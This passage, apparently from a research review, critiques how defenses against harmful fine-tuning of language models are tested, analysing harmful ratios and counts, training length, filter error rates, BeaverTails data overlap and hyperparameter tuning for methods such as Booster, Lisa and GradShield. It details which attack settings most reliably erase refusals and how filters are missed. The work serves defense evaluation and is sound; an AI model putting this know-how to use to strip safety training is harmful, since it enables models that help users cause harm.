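It equals *p* only when the two lengths are the same. The shares above apply if the training code averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch. If the code first averages within each example, every example counts equally and the harmful share is 10% again. Some code also trains the model on the questions, which would dilute the harmful answers in an SST2 file. Papers on defenses seldom describe these choices.

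Answer length would explain why GSM8K does less damage than SST2, and why AGNEWS, which also has very short labels, is close to SST2 on Llama2-7B. It doesn't explain why AGNEWS scores 15 points lower than SST2 on Llama3-8B. It also doesn't fit AlpacaEval well, because AlpacaEval's long answers should dilute the harmful ones even more than math solutions do, though the longer training may outweigh the dilution there. Adding a long, harmless explanation to every SST2 label would test directly whether longer answers lower the harmful score.

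**Similarity to harmful data.** SST2 looks nothing like a harmful question with a harmful answer. GSM8K is closer because it pairs questions with worked answers, and AlpacaEval is closer still. In their survey, Huang and colleagues looked for signs that this similarity matters by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama2-7B on benign data alone and tracking its loss on harmful question-answer pairs. A falling loss means that the model is assigning higher probability to the harmful answers.

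Training on SST2 slightly raised the loss on harmful data, while training on GSM8K lowered it, though by less than training on harmful data did. This held for both the harmful examples used in the attack and others the model never trained on. Neither benign dataset raised the harmful score much in this experiment, but that doesn't settle whether benign data alone can break a model's refusals.

Huang and colleagues think this is probably because GSM8K, like the harmful data, consists of questions and answers, so learning to answer one kind of question also makes answers to the other kind more likely. SST2 is a classification task and has less in common with the harmful data. They don't test this explanation, and GSM8K and SST2 also differ in answer length, vocabulary and difficulty, any of which could affect the loss.

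Even if the conjecture is right, it can't explain the harmful scores. It suggests that GSM8K should make an attack stronger and SST2 should make it weaker, but the undefended models became less harmful with GSM8K. Either similarity has a small effect compared with answer length, or the loss on harmful data predicts behavior poorly.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. After safety training, the Booster model had a loss of 1.74 on harmful data, compared with 3.92 for a model with ordinary safety training. Yet both gave harmful answers to less than 2% of test prompts after fine-tuning on SST2 without harmful examples. A model can assign a fairly high probability to harmful answers and still refuse, because it assigns a higher probability to refusals.

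Based on the SST2 loss curves, Huang and colleagues suggest a new defense in the Booster paper, in which safety training would prepare the model so that benign fine-tuning sharply raises the harmful loss. This would offset the effect of the harmful examples. On GSM8K, benign fine-tuning lowers the harmful loss, so the defense would first have to reverse that effect.

### Uniform tasks are easy to filter

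Every benign example from SST2 has the same instruction and a one-word answer, so a few lines of code could find the harmful examples by format alone. It is therefore hard to believe the usual assumption that harmful examples can't easily be told apart from benign ones. Defenses that filter or reweight the user's data may benefit from the difference in format without their developers intending it.

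Ham and colleagues' defense uses a safety-trained "teacher" model to remove harmful prompts from the user's file and guide training on the rest. The teacher caught at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts with all four tasks. It kept at least 95% of the harmless prompts from SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, but only 77% of those from AlpacaEval. The defense still had a low harmful score on AlpacaEval (2.4), but a customer might object to losing almost a quarter of their harmless data.

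Antibody may have a similar weakness. It weights each example by how probable its answer is compared with a stock refusal. Its harmful score was below 1.5 with the three more uniform tasks but 24.2 with AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's open questions have long and varied answers, as harmful questions often do, so the weights may separate benign from harmful examples less cleanly. This explanation is a guess, because Nguyen and colleagues show the separation in only one setting.

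### What customers fine-tune on

SST2 dates from 2013, AGNEWS from 2015, GSM8K from 2021 and AlpacaEval from 2023. In their survey, Huang and colleagues justify using SST2 by saying that it reflects one potential use of fine-tuning and is publicly available. Companies still need to sort text into categories, and a small fine-tuned model is a cheap way to do it. A customer in 2026 seems less likely to pay to fine-tune a model on grade-school math, or on general questions that current models already answer well.

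Fine-tuning services keep their customers' files private, so any description of them is partly guesswork. They probably include support conversations, documents in a house style, code, and records of an AI agent using a company's software. These have longer and more varied answers than SST2, and some contain material that a filter could mistake for harm, such as complaints from angry customers. Dialogue summarization is probably the closest of the usual benign tasks to this customer data.

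Researchers have also used other data, but inconsistently. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, and OpenOrca, which trains reasoning. SOMF, a defense applied after fine-tuning, was tested on Chinese, English, Hindi, code and math. Other groups have studied how fine-tuning affects the safety of telecommunications models or models that act as agents.

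A bigger change is the move away from training on fixed answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the model writes its own answers and training favors those that score well. Several attack papers from 2025 use this kind of training. A harmful ratio is hard to apply here because the user's file doesn't have to contain any harmful answers. The harm could instead lie in the prompts or the scoring rule.

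Defense papers have been slow to adopt benign tasks other than the usual four. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) and Ham and colleagues still use these four, which at least keeps their results comparable with older ones. But the tasks are less varied than they seem, because two of them are classification tasks with very short answers.

A researcher with time for only two tasks would do better to use SST2, for comparison with earlier work, and a task with long, varied answers, such as Alpaca or dialogue summaries. Alpaca is large enough to avoid AlpacaEval's shortage of examples, so both runs can have the same number of examples and weight updates. GSM8K is worth adding if the model is good enough at math that a loss of ability would be visible. The paper should report the average length of the benign and harmful answers and how the training code averages the loss. Without these details, a reader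 can't tell whether "10% harmful" data accounted for a tenth of what the model learned or most of it.

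## Setting the harmful ratio and the number of harmful examples

A harmful ratio of 10% means 10 harmful examples in a file of 100 and 1,000 in a file of 10,000. Most papers vary the harmful ratio *p* and keep the sample number *n* at about 1,000, so the harmful count *k* = *p* × *n* rises with the ratio, and readers can't tell whether the ratio or the count causes the damage. In the few tests that vary both, the count seems to predict the damage better than the ratio does, and a longer training run seems to increase the damage.

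### The arithmetic of a training run

In the default Booster test, *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, so *k* = 100. Huang and colleagues train in batches of 10, updating the model's weights once per batch by the average of the changes computed for each example. One pass through the file takes 100 updates, and 20 passes take 2,000. The model processes each of the 100 harmful examples 20 times, for a total of 2,000, or an average of one per update.

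With *E* passes and batches of *B* examples, the general formulas are:

- weight updates = *E* × *n* / *B*
- harmful examples processed, counting repeats = *E* × *k*
- average harmful examples per update = *B* × *p*

The ratio determines only the average number of harmful examples per update. The table applies the formulas to some files in the Booster paper, all with 20 passes and batches of 10.

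| File | Harmful count | Weight updates | Harmful examples processed | Harmful examples per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 5% of 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 10% of 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 20% of 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| 10% of 2,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |

Batch size also matters, though papers rarely draw attention to it. Nguyen and colleagues use the same model, number of examples, number of passes and learning rate as Huang and colleagues' Booster test, but batches of 16, which gives about 1,250 updates instead of 2,000. On GSM8K, their undefended model has a harmful score of 15.6 at a 10% harmful ratio and 23.9 at 20%, compared with 23.2 and 40.0 in the Booster test. Mixing in 20% harmful data therefore did about as much damage in their test as 10% did in Booster's. The papers also use different test prompts,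 so the number of updates may explain only part of the gap.

### How scores change as the ratio rises

Huang and colleagues raised the ratio from 0 to 0.2 with *n* fixed at 1,000 and SST2 as the benign task. These are the harmful scores:

| Method | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
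| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Booster stays well ahead of the other methods, but its advantage shrinks as the harmful ratio rises. Its score is 78% lower than the undefended model's at a ratio of 0.05, 75% lower at 0.1 and 59% lower at 0.2. Huang and colleagues say that an increase in scores at higher ratios is a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses.

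Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed GradShield, tested Booster at higher harmful ratios in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. Booster's harmful score reached 40.6 at a ratio of 0.3 and 68.4 at 0.4, which is worse than the undefended model at 0.2. It stayed between 75.9 and 77.5 at ratios from 0.5 to 1.0, where every example was harmful. Other undefended and poorly defended models also level off between about 70 and 80, perhaps because some test prompts seldom draw an answer that the moderation model flags. Once scores are that high, a harsher attack can't reveal further differences between defenses.

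The effect of a given harmful ratio also depends on how much safety training the starting model has had. Ham and colleagues gave Llama3-8B different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, with GSM8K as the benign task. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, the model scored 48.1 after 1,000 safety-training examples, 22.8 after 5,000 and 16.2 after 10,000. At a ratio of 0.5, the scores were 79.8, 71.1 and 71.3. The additional safety training helped much more at the lower ratio.

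Harmful data can improve performance on the benign task. In the Booster test, the undefended model labeled 81.5% of SST2 sentences correctly after training on clean data and 91.7% after training on data that was 5% harmful. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training had made the model refuse harmless requests too. Hu, Shen and colleagues think the harmful examples undid some of that. If so, part of the accuracy in a mixed-data test comes from the harmful examples.

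### The same harmful count in a larger file

Huang and colleagues also held the ratio at 0.1 and varied the number of examples from 500 to 2,500. Together with the ratio experiment, this gives pairs of files with the same number of harmful examples but different ratios. The table shows the harmful scores on SST2 and GSM8K.

| Harmful count | File | Undefended, SST2 | Booster, SST2 | Lisa, SST2 | Undefended, GSM8K | Booster, GSM8K | Lisa, GSM8K |
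|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% of 500 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 5% of 1,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 150 | 15% of 1,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| 150 | 10% of 1,500 | 63.9 | 20.1 | 33.5 | 41.6 | 18.1 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 20% of 1,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 14.9 |
| 200 | 10% of 2,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 | 46.7 | 58.6 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

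Adding benign examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made the attack stronger, though one might expect dilution to weaken it. With 200 harmful examples, the undefended model's harmful score on SST2 was 61.7 when they made up 20% of the file and 74.0 when they made up 10%. Vaccine and RepNoise followed the same pattern. Across the five methods, two tasks and three harmful counts, the file with the lower ratio gave the higher harmful score in 28 of 30 comparisons. Both exceptions were Lisa on GSM8K.

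Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, and harmfulness differed between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The Booster paper gives one score per setting, so a difference like 3.8 versus 4.8 means little. But chance is unlikely to produce 28 out of 30, even though the comparisons aren't fully independent.

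The most likely explanation is training length. Both files with 200 harmful examples expose the model to 4,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, but the larger file spreads them over 4,000 weight updates instead of 2,000. When Huang and colleagues tracked the undefended model during training, its harmful score still seemed to be rising after 2,000 updates.

The choice of optimizer, the rule for updating the model's weights after each batch, may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this directly. Huang and colleagues use AdamW, which makes the size of each update depend only weakly on how large a change the batch calls for. SST2 is easy, and once the model has learned it, the benign examples call for hardly any change. A single harmful example in a batch of 10 could then determine much of the update's direction, and AdamW would still make the update fairly large. Twice as many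 updates would move the model further toward harmful answers.

An experiment could separate dilution from training length by training on the file with 200 harmful examples out of 2,000 in batches of 20. Twenty passes would then take 2,000 updates with an average of two harmful examples each, the same as for 200 out of 1,000 in batches of 10. The only difference would be the extra benign data. If the larger file still gave a higher score, training length couldn't be the reason. The learning rate would also have to stay the same, because it can change the results a great deal. Booster's harmful score climbs quickly with the learning rate in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, and *DataRx* (2026) also compares safety loss across learning rates.

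Lisa's exceptions fit the same explanation, because a longer run also gives the model more of Lisa's safety training. Ham and colleagues' results also suggest that a lower harmful ratio weakens the attack when a defense keeps showing the model safety examples. They tested one file with 250 harmful examples out of 2,500 and another with 300 out of 1,000. The undefended model scored 63.2 with the larger file and 57.3 with the smaller one, although the larger file had fewer harmful examples and a third of the ratio. Lisa scored 11.3 with the larger file and 25.9 with the smaller one. SafeInstr, which also trains on safety examples, scored 11.3 and 30.9.

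### Count and share in a layer-freezing defense

Testing a defense with very small fine-tuning files shows more clearly whether the number of harmful examples or their ratio matters. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied layer freezing, in which the provider lets fine-tuning change only some of the model's layers. They froze the first 18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Restoring the original model's internal state in this region had brought refusals back after an attack.

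They then fine-tuned on harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, either alone or mixed with enough Alpaca instructions to bring the total to 100 examples. They measured safety as the share of harmful AdvBench prompts that the model refused in fluent text. This share was 92% to 96% before fine-tuning. The ranges below cover three random seeds.

| Harmful examples | File size | Harmful ratio | Refusals, no freezing | Refusals, layers frozen |
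|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0–5% | 91–96% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35 | 100 | 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0–1% |

Each mixed file has 100 examples, so the number of harmful examples always equals their percentage, and these files alone can't separate the effects of the two. The runs with only harmful data contradict Lee and colleagues' description of the defense's limit as a fraction that the attacker chooses. Freezing protects the model against a five-example file that is 100% harmful but fails against a 100-example file that is 15% harmful.

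The number of harmful examples fits the results in all five rows and in two other harmful-only runs, where freezing still worked with 10 examples but failed with 25. A limit between 10 and 15 harmful examples would account for every result on this model.

Training length may also have had a small effect. Lee and colleagues use batches of 4 and three passes over the data, so five examples take 6 updates and 100 examples take 75. With five harmful examples, the longer run produced somewhat fewer refusals, the same direction as in the Booster comparisons. But the ranges for the two runs overlap, and each covers only three seeds.

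The limit varies by model. With 25 harmful examples and no other data, freezing kept refusals at 95% to 98% in OLMo-2-7B, but at only 33% to 60% in Qwen2.5-14B and 21% to 52% in Tulu-3-8B. With 100 examples, freezing failed on all six models that Lee and colleagues tested. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of Llama gave 2% to 6% refusals with 5 harmful examples in 100, so the protection depended on the position of the frozen layers, not only their number.

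Counting refusals also overstates how completely freezing failed. Some answers from frozen models condemned a request without using any of the refusal phrases on the researchers' list. With 35 harmful examples in 100, Llama Guard judged 64% to 86% of the frozen model's answers unsafe, compared with 98% to 100% without freezing.

### Which ratios papers test

The papers differ widely in how far they raise the ratio:

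| Defense | Ratios tested | Harmful examples | Result at the lowest ratio | Result at the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 200 | Harmful score 1.9 | Harmful score 25.5 |
| Antibody | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 250 | Harmful score 1.0 | Harmful score 1.3 |
| Layer freezing | 0.05 to 0.35 | 5 to 35 | 74–92% refusals | 0–4% refusals |
| Refusal-Teacher | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 500 | Harmful score 0.9 | Harmful score 0.9 |
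| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 1,000 | Harmful score 1.1 | Harmful score 1.8 |
| GradShield, one round | 0.1 to 0.9 | 100 to 900 | 1% attack success | 95% attack success |

Ham and colleagues developed Refusal-Teacher, a defense that uses a safety-trained teacher, and Hu, Shen and colleagues developed the Bayesian Data Scheduler. The results come from each defense's own developers, who used different tasks and measures, so only the change within a row is informative.

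The harmful ratio can change which defense works best. In Nguyen and colleagues' GSM8K tests, Booster had a harmful score of 2.9 at a ratio of 0.1, compared with 3.8 for Lisa (lower is better). Lisa was slightly ahead at 0.15, and at 0.25 it scored 8.2 to Booster's 13.5. Vaccine lowered the score from 10.7 with no defense to 7.2 at a ratio of 0.05, but was slightly worse than no defense at 0.25.

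Ham and colleagues found even larger reversals on Llama3-8B, again with 1,000 examples and GSM8K. For the results in the last column, they first ran the file through a version of Llama Guard they had trained to detect harmful examples.

| Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 1.5 |
| RepNoise | 2.7 | 29.9 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 1.3 |
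| Vaccine | 1.3 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Booster | 2.3 | 5.9 | 65.1 | 75.0 | 1.5 |
| Lisa | 1.4 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 49.2 | 1.3 |
| SafeInstr | 1.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 53.7 | 1.1 |
| LDIFS | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 14.7 | 0.9 |

At a harmful ratio of 0.1, Booster cuts the harmful score by almost two-thirds compared with no defense, and it performs about as well as Vaccine and Lisa. At 0.3, it performs worse than no defense, and a provider who saw only the results at 0.1 would have no warning of this.

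LDIFS, which limits how far fine-tuning can shift the model's internal representations, resists harmful fine-tuning best without a filter, but it does so by learning little. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, the model trained with LDIFS solved 16.7% of the math problems, compared with 39.9% for the undefended model.

### Why filters behave differently

An alignment-stage defense gives the model a fixed amount of resistance. Every harmful example in the user's file then reaches the model and weakens that resistance, so the defense fails with enough harmful examples and updates.

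A filter removes most of the harmful examples before they can affect the weights. If it misses a fraction *m* of harmful examples and wrongly removes a fraction *f* of benign ones, the ratio after filtering is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

For the moderation model in Huang and colleagues' survey, *m* is 7.71% and *f* is 3.64%. At these rates, filtering makes the number of harmful examples per benign example about 12.5 times smaller, whatever the original ratio. For a file of 1,000, that gives:

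| Harmful examples uploaded | Harmful examples left | Benign examples left | Ratio after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 915 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 8 | 867 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 15 | 771 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 39 | 482 | 7.4% |
| 900 | 69 | 96 | 42% |

Filtering leaves 39 harmful examples even in a half-harmful file, fewer than in the mildest attack in the Booster paper. This explains why filtering flattens the curves in Ham and colleagues' test. Their filter probably made fewer mistakes than the one in the survey, since they trained it on BeaverTails, the source of the attack data. With their filter, even the undefended model scored no higher than 1.9 at any ratio.

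But filtering can't replace the missing task data. Ham and colleagues' model, defended only by filtering, solved 43.7% of the math problems when the training data was clean and 38.1% when half of it was harmful. In the second case it had only about half as many math examples to learn from, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected with any defense.

**Filters that adapt to the file.** The calculation assumes that the filter's error rates stay the same as the ratio changes. GradShield's don't. It scores each example by how much training on it would push the model away from refusing, then fits one or two bell curves to the scores and uses them to guess where to separate harmful examples from benign ones. The guess therefore depends on the mixture. Hu and colleagues tested GradShield on files of 1,000 dialogue summaries and LAT-Harmful examples:

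| Harmful ratio | Attack success, undefended (%) | After one round of filtering (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 | not run |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | not run |
| 0.5 | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 95 | 25 |

One round is enough up to a ratio of 0.3 but does almost nothing at 0.9. Presumably the first guess works best when benign examples are the majority and harmful ones stand out. The second round refits the curves to the remaining examples, which are easier to separate. GradShield also tests the fine-tuned model's safety, and the provider can reject the request if the model keeps failing.

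The undefended column hardly changes because 100 LAT-Harmful examples already break the model almost completely. Raising the ratio therefore tests how well GradShield sorts the examples but doesn't measure the model's own resistance.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler is a defense that keeps every example in the user's data but gives each one a weight. It trains on this data together with 1,000 safety examples. An example's weight falls if the model fits it worse than the weighted average for the user's data. Harmful examples tend to fit badly and lose weight because they conflict with the safety data.

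The harmful score of 1.8 at a ratio of 1.0 is surprising because the weights are relative. When every example is harmful, no benign example can take weight away from the harmful ones. The continuing safety training must account for much of the low score. Ham and colleagues got a strong effect from safety data with no filter or weights. They started from a model without safety training and trained it on the user's data and 1,000 safety examples at the same time. Its harmful score was only 2.0 at a ratio of 0.1 and 15.7 at 0.5.

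Antibody also uses relative weights, but within each batch of 16. At a ratio of 0.25, the highest that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a batch with only harmful examples is extremely rare. At 0.9, about 18% of batches would contain only harmful examples, and their weights would still add up to 1. Antibody's safety training might still protect the model at that ratio, but the paper's results don't show that it would, even though they barely change up to 0.25.

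### The case for small ratios

A test with 5% or 10% harmful data reasonably imitates a careless customer whose file contains some harmful material by accident. It also leaves enough benign data to measure accuracy and keeps most undefended models' scores below the level where they stop rising. Hossain and colleagues include settings of 5% and 30% in SafeTuneBed, and another benchmark, TamperBench, has an attack with only 2%.

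The best argument for small ratios is that providers filter the data users upload. At the survey's error rates, filtering would reduce a file's harmful share from 10% to 0.9%. To get the standard 100 harmful and 900 benign examples past the filter, a user would have to upload about 1,300 harmful and 930 benign ones. The filter would flag more than half of that file, and the provider could refuse it. By this reasoning, the usual 10% is a harsher test than a filtered service would face, and 1% would be more realistic.

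But these error rates apply to ordinary harmful examples, and a determined attacker would look for ones that the filter misses. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 83 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful instructions, and a filter that did no better would reduce a 10% harmful ratio only slightly. Counting harmful examples is also unreliable when harmful content sits inside otherwise benign examples, because the file can then weaken the model's safety even though its stated harmful ratio is zero.

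A small ratio doesn't guarantee a small count either. If a customer uploads 10,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the same filter leaves about 77 harmful examples. The ratio is still 0.9%, but the count is almost ten times as high as in the file of 1,000. Judging by the Booster comparisons, the extra benign examples might not make those 77 any less damaging, although Huang and colleagues never tested a nonzero ratio below 5%.

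The effect of the eight harmful examples left in the smaller file is also hard to predict. In the Booster test on SST2, the undefended model's harmful score rose from 1.3 with no harmful examples to 21.9 with 50. If the increase is linear, eight would give a score of about 5. But Lee and colleagues needed just five harmful examples in 100 to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from over 90% to 10% or less. Their learning rate was 20 times that of the Booster test, and they also used a different model, harmful data and measure of safety. The eight examples might barely affect a model trained with Booster's settings, but could remove most refusals from one trained with Lee and colleagues' settings.

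Small ratios can also make a defense look stronger. Hu, Shen and colleagues say that earlier evaluations stayed at low ratios because existing defenses struggle at higher ones. They have an interest in making this claim because their own defense does well at higher ratios, but Booster's collapse between 0.1 and 0.3 supports it. Attackers can choose the ratio, so a claim that a defense stops deliberate attacks needs results at ratios well above 0.2, or a filter that would reject files with that much harmful data.

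For a claim about careless customers, it would be more useful to vary the number of harmful examples and the file size separately, for example with 10, 50 and 200 harmful examples in files of 1,000 and 5,000 examples. The harmful ratio would then range from 0.2% to 20%. With the same batch size and number of passes, the larger files would take five times as many updates, so at least one pair of runs should use the same number of updates for both file sizes.

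## Keeping the defender's, attacker's and test data apart

A test of a harmful fine-tuning defense can use harmful data to train the defense, carry out the attack, and test the model afterwards. In their survey, Huang and colleagues say that each purpose needs different examples, since a defense's success means little if the defender already has the attacker's data. Using different examples keeps a defense from memorizing the attack, but they can all still come from one dataset and be very similar. Researchers can also give a defense an unfair advantage by choosing its settings using the same attack on which they later report results.

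### Separate examples can still be alike

The two releases described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) have far fewer distinct questions than their sizes suggest. The smaller has 30,207 question-answer pairs but only 7,774 distinct questions, because most questions have three answers and about a fifth have six. The larger has 333,963 entries but only 99,734 distinct pairs, because several crowdworkers labeled each pair. Those pairs cover 16,851 questions.

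Shuffling and splitting the entries can therefore give the defender and the attacker the same question with different answers. In the larger release, both could even get the same answer. Suppose a question in the smaller release has three unsafe answers and the attacker gets one of them. If the defender draws 5,000 of the roughly 17,300 unsafe pairs at random, it has about a 49% chance of getting at least one of the other two.

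The version by Rosati and colleagues, which supplies Booster's training data, has the same problem. Its 18,106 entries outnumber the distinct questions in all of BeaverTails, so some questions must repeat. Huang and colleagues say that Booster's harmful examples differ from the attacker's, but they don't say whether the questions also differ.

Examples with different questions still have a lot in common. Most of the questions are opening lines from red-teaming conversations, with fewer than 14 words on average, and Alpaca-7B's answers average 61 words. A defender who has seen a few hundred of these pairs knows roughly what the rest look like.

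For Booster, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on attack examples and tracked the loss on both those examples and harmful examples that the models never trained on. The two losses changed in much the same way, which the researchers expected because both sets come from the same distribution. By the same reasoning, some of what a defense learns from its own harmful set should carry over to the attacker's.

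### What shared sources could hide in the Booster test

In the default Booster test, nearly everything related to harm comes from BeaverTails:

| Part of the test | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 5,000 harmful questions with refusals | BeaverTails, version with refusals |
| Defender's harmful set | 5,000 harmful questions with harmful answers | BeaverTails, version with refusals |
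| Attack | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | BeaverTails |
| Test prompts | 1,000 harmful questions | BeaverTails test set |
| Judge | One classifier | Trained on BeaverTails |

The safety training teaches every model, including the undefended baseline, to refuse BeaverTails questions, and the test uses more questions of the same kind. All the models may therefore look safer than they would on unfamiliar requests, but this shouldn't favor one defense over another.

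Defenses that use a harmful dataset have an advantage, because the defender's harmful data resembles the attacker's. This may partly explain why Booster outperformed Vaccine and Lisa, which don't use such data. But having the data isn't enough by itself, since RepNoise also used it and did only slightly better than no defense.

Because the test prompts resemble both the defender's and the attacker's data, the test can't show whether a defended model would also refuse other kinds of requests. The number of prompts may also be misleading. *SAFETY-J* (2024), a paper on judging safety, reports that the BeaverTails test set has 3,021 question-answer pairs, which matches the smaller release. With almost four answers per question, that would be only about 780 distinct questions. If Huang and colleagues drew their 1,000 prompts from this set, either some prompts repeat or some questions have answers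 in both the training and test data. Repeats would make the sample less informative than it seems, and shared questions would mean that the defender or attacker could have trained on a test prompt.

The classifier learned to recognize harm by training on Alpaca-7B's answers, and Booster learned to resist the same kind of answers. If a model gave harmful advice in a very different style, both Booster and the classifier might miss it, and the harmful score would stay low. The labels used to train the classifier are also uncertain. In the larger release, crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe.

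Huang and colleagues also use the same prompt template for safety training, fine-tuning and testing. This is realistic for a service that puts every customer's data into its own template, but less realistic for one that lets customers write their own system prompts.

### Fifty examples from the right source

Booster needs surprisingly little harmful data. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the defender's harmful set and got these results:

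| Harmful examples for the defense | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.9 | 94.2 |
| 10 | 61.0 | 93.1 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 93.8 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 91.9 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 93.0 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 93.2 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 93.5 |

Booster does worse than the undefended baseline (33.7) when it has 20 examples or fewer, but it works about as well with 50 as with 5,000. Huang and colleagues conclude that 50 examples are enough to simulate the attack accurately.

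If Booster needs only 50 harmful examples, a provider could collect them in an afternoon. That is an average of fewer than four for each of BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm. Booster also trains for 10,000 steps, so if it uses 10 harmful examples per step, it repeats each of the 50 about 2,000 times. Either the model learns something general about harmful answers, or it learns what BeaverTails answers have in common, such as Alpaca-7B's style. The experiment can't show which, because the attack and the test also use BeaverTails. Repeating it with an attack from another source would help.

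With 5,000 examples, Booster scores 4.0 here but 8.3 in the main results, although 5,000 is the default. This gap is unexplained, though chance may account for some of it. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues turned off Booster's simulated step, which should make it identical to the undefended baseline, and got 31.8 instead of 33.7. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but the fall from 54.0 to 5.1 is far too large to dismiss as chance.

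### Tuning a defense on the attack it will face

Booster has two main settings. During safety training, it minimizes

*f*(*w*) + *λ* [*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′)],

where *w* stands for the model's weights, *f* is the loss on the safety examples, and *h* is the loss on the defender's harmful set. The weights *w*′ are those the model would have after one simulated step of harmful training, and *α* is the size of that step. The part in brackets is the improvement that Booster penalizes, and *λ* determines how much this penalty counts relative to the safety examples.

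Huang and colleagues changed one setting at a time, using the default attack with SST2. The defaults are *λ* = 5 and *α* = 0.1.

| Setting | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.1 | 25.6 | 93.4 |
| *λ* = 20 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
| *λ* = 50 | 23.4 | 93.6 |
| *λ* = 100 | 77.2 | 93.6 |
| *α* = 0 | 31.8 | 93.4 |
| *α* = 0.01 | 4.7 | 92.8 |
| *α* = 0.1 (default) | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| *α* = 0.5 | 72.4 | 92.7 |
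| *α* = 1 | 78.0 | 89.1 |

So the same defense can work extremely well or be much worse than no defense. Accuracy on the customer's task is almost no help in detecting this, since it is slightly higher at the worst value of *λ* than at the best. Huang and colleagues suspect that a very large *λ* keeps the model from learning the safety examples well, and that a very large *α* no longer resembles real fine-tuning.

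A provider has to choose a defense's settings before any customer uploads a file. If a researcher tries several values against an attack and reports the best score on that attack, they have used information the provider wouldn't have.

Part of the resulting advantage is luck. If ten settings all have a true harmful score of 10, and the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 7 on average, so the researcher will report a 3-point improvement that doesn't exist. The rest is real but may hold only under similar training conditions. A certain *α* might suit the default learning rate and number of updates but fail in a longer run.

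It isn't clear whether this happened with Booster. Huang and colleagues refer readers to Appendix B for how they selected their settings, but it doesn't explain how they chose *λ* and *α*. In Appendix C, they report trying five values for Vaccine's main setting and four for Lisa's, but don't name the data they used to compare them. For RepNoise, they give only the final values.

In their favor, the default settings aren't the best ones in the table. If they had chosen the settings with the lowest harmful score on the default attack, they could have reported 4.7 or 5.2 instead of 8.3. They also used the same settings for all four benign tasks, even though they found that the best values differ from task to task.

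If they did choose the settings using SST2, the other three tasks are a fairer test. Booster still did well on AGNEWS but barely helped on AlpacaEval. Even if the weak AlpacaEval result is due to longer runs, a provider who had tuned Booster only on short runs would face the same problem.

### Better ways to separate the data

The easiest improvement is to remove repeated question-answer pairs and then assign each question, with all its answers, to the defender, the attacker or the test. This takes a few lines of code, but it won't catch reworded versions of the same question. Finding those requires a search for similar text.

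A researcher can also split the data by category of harm. The defender might train on fraud and drugs while the attacker trains on violence and hate speech. Since the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread to kinds of harm missing from the attack data, such a test would show whether a defense also protects against kinds of harm missing from the defender's data.

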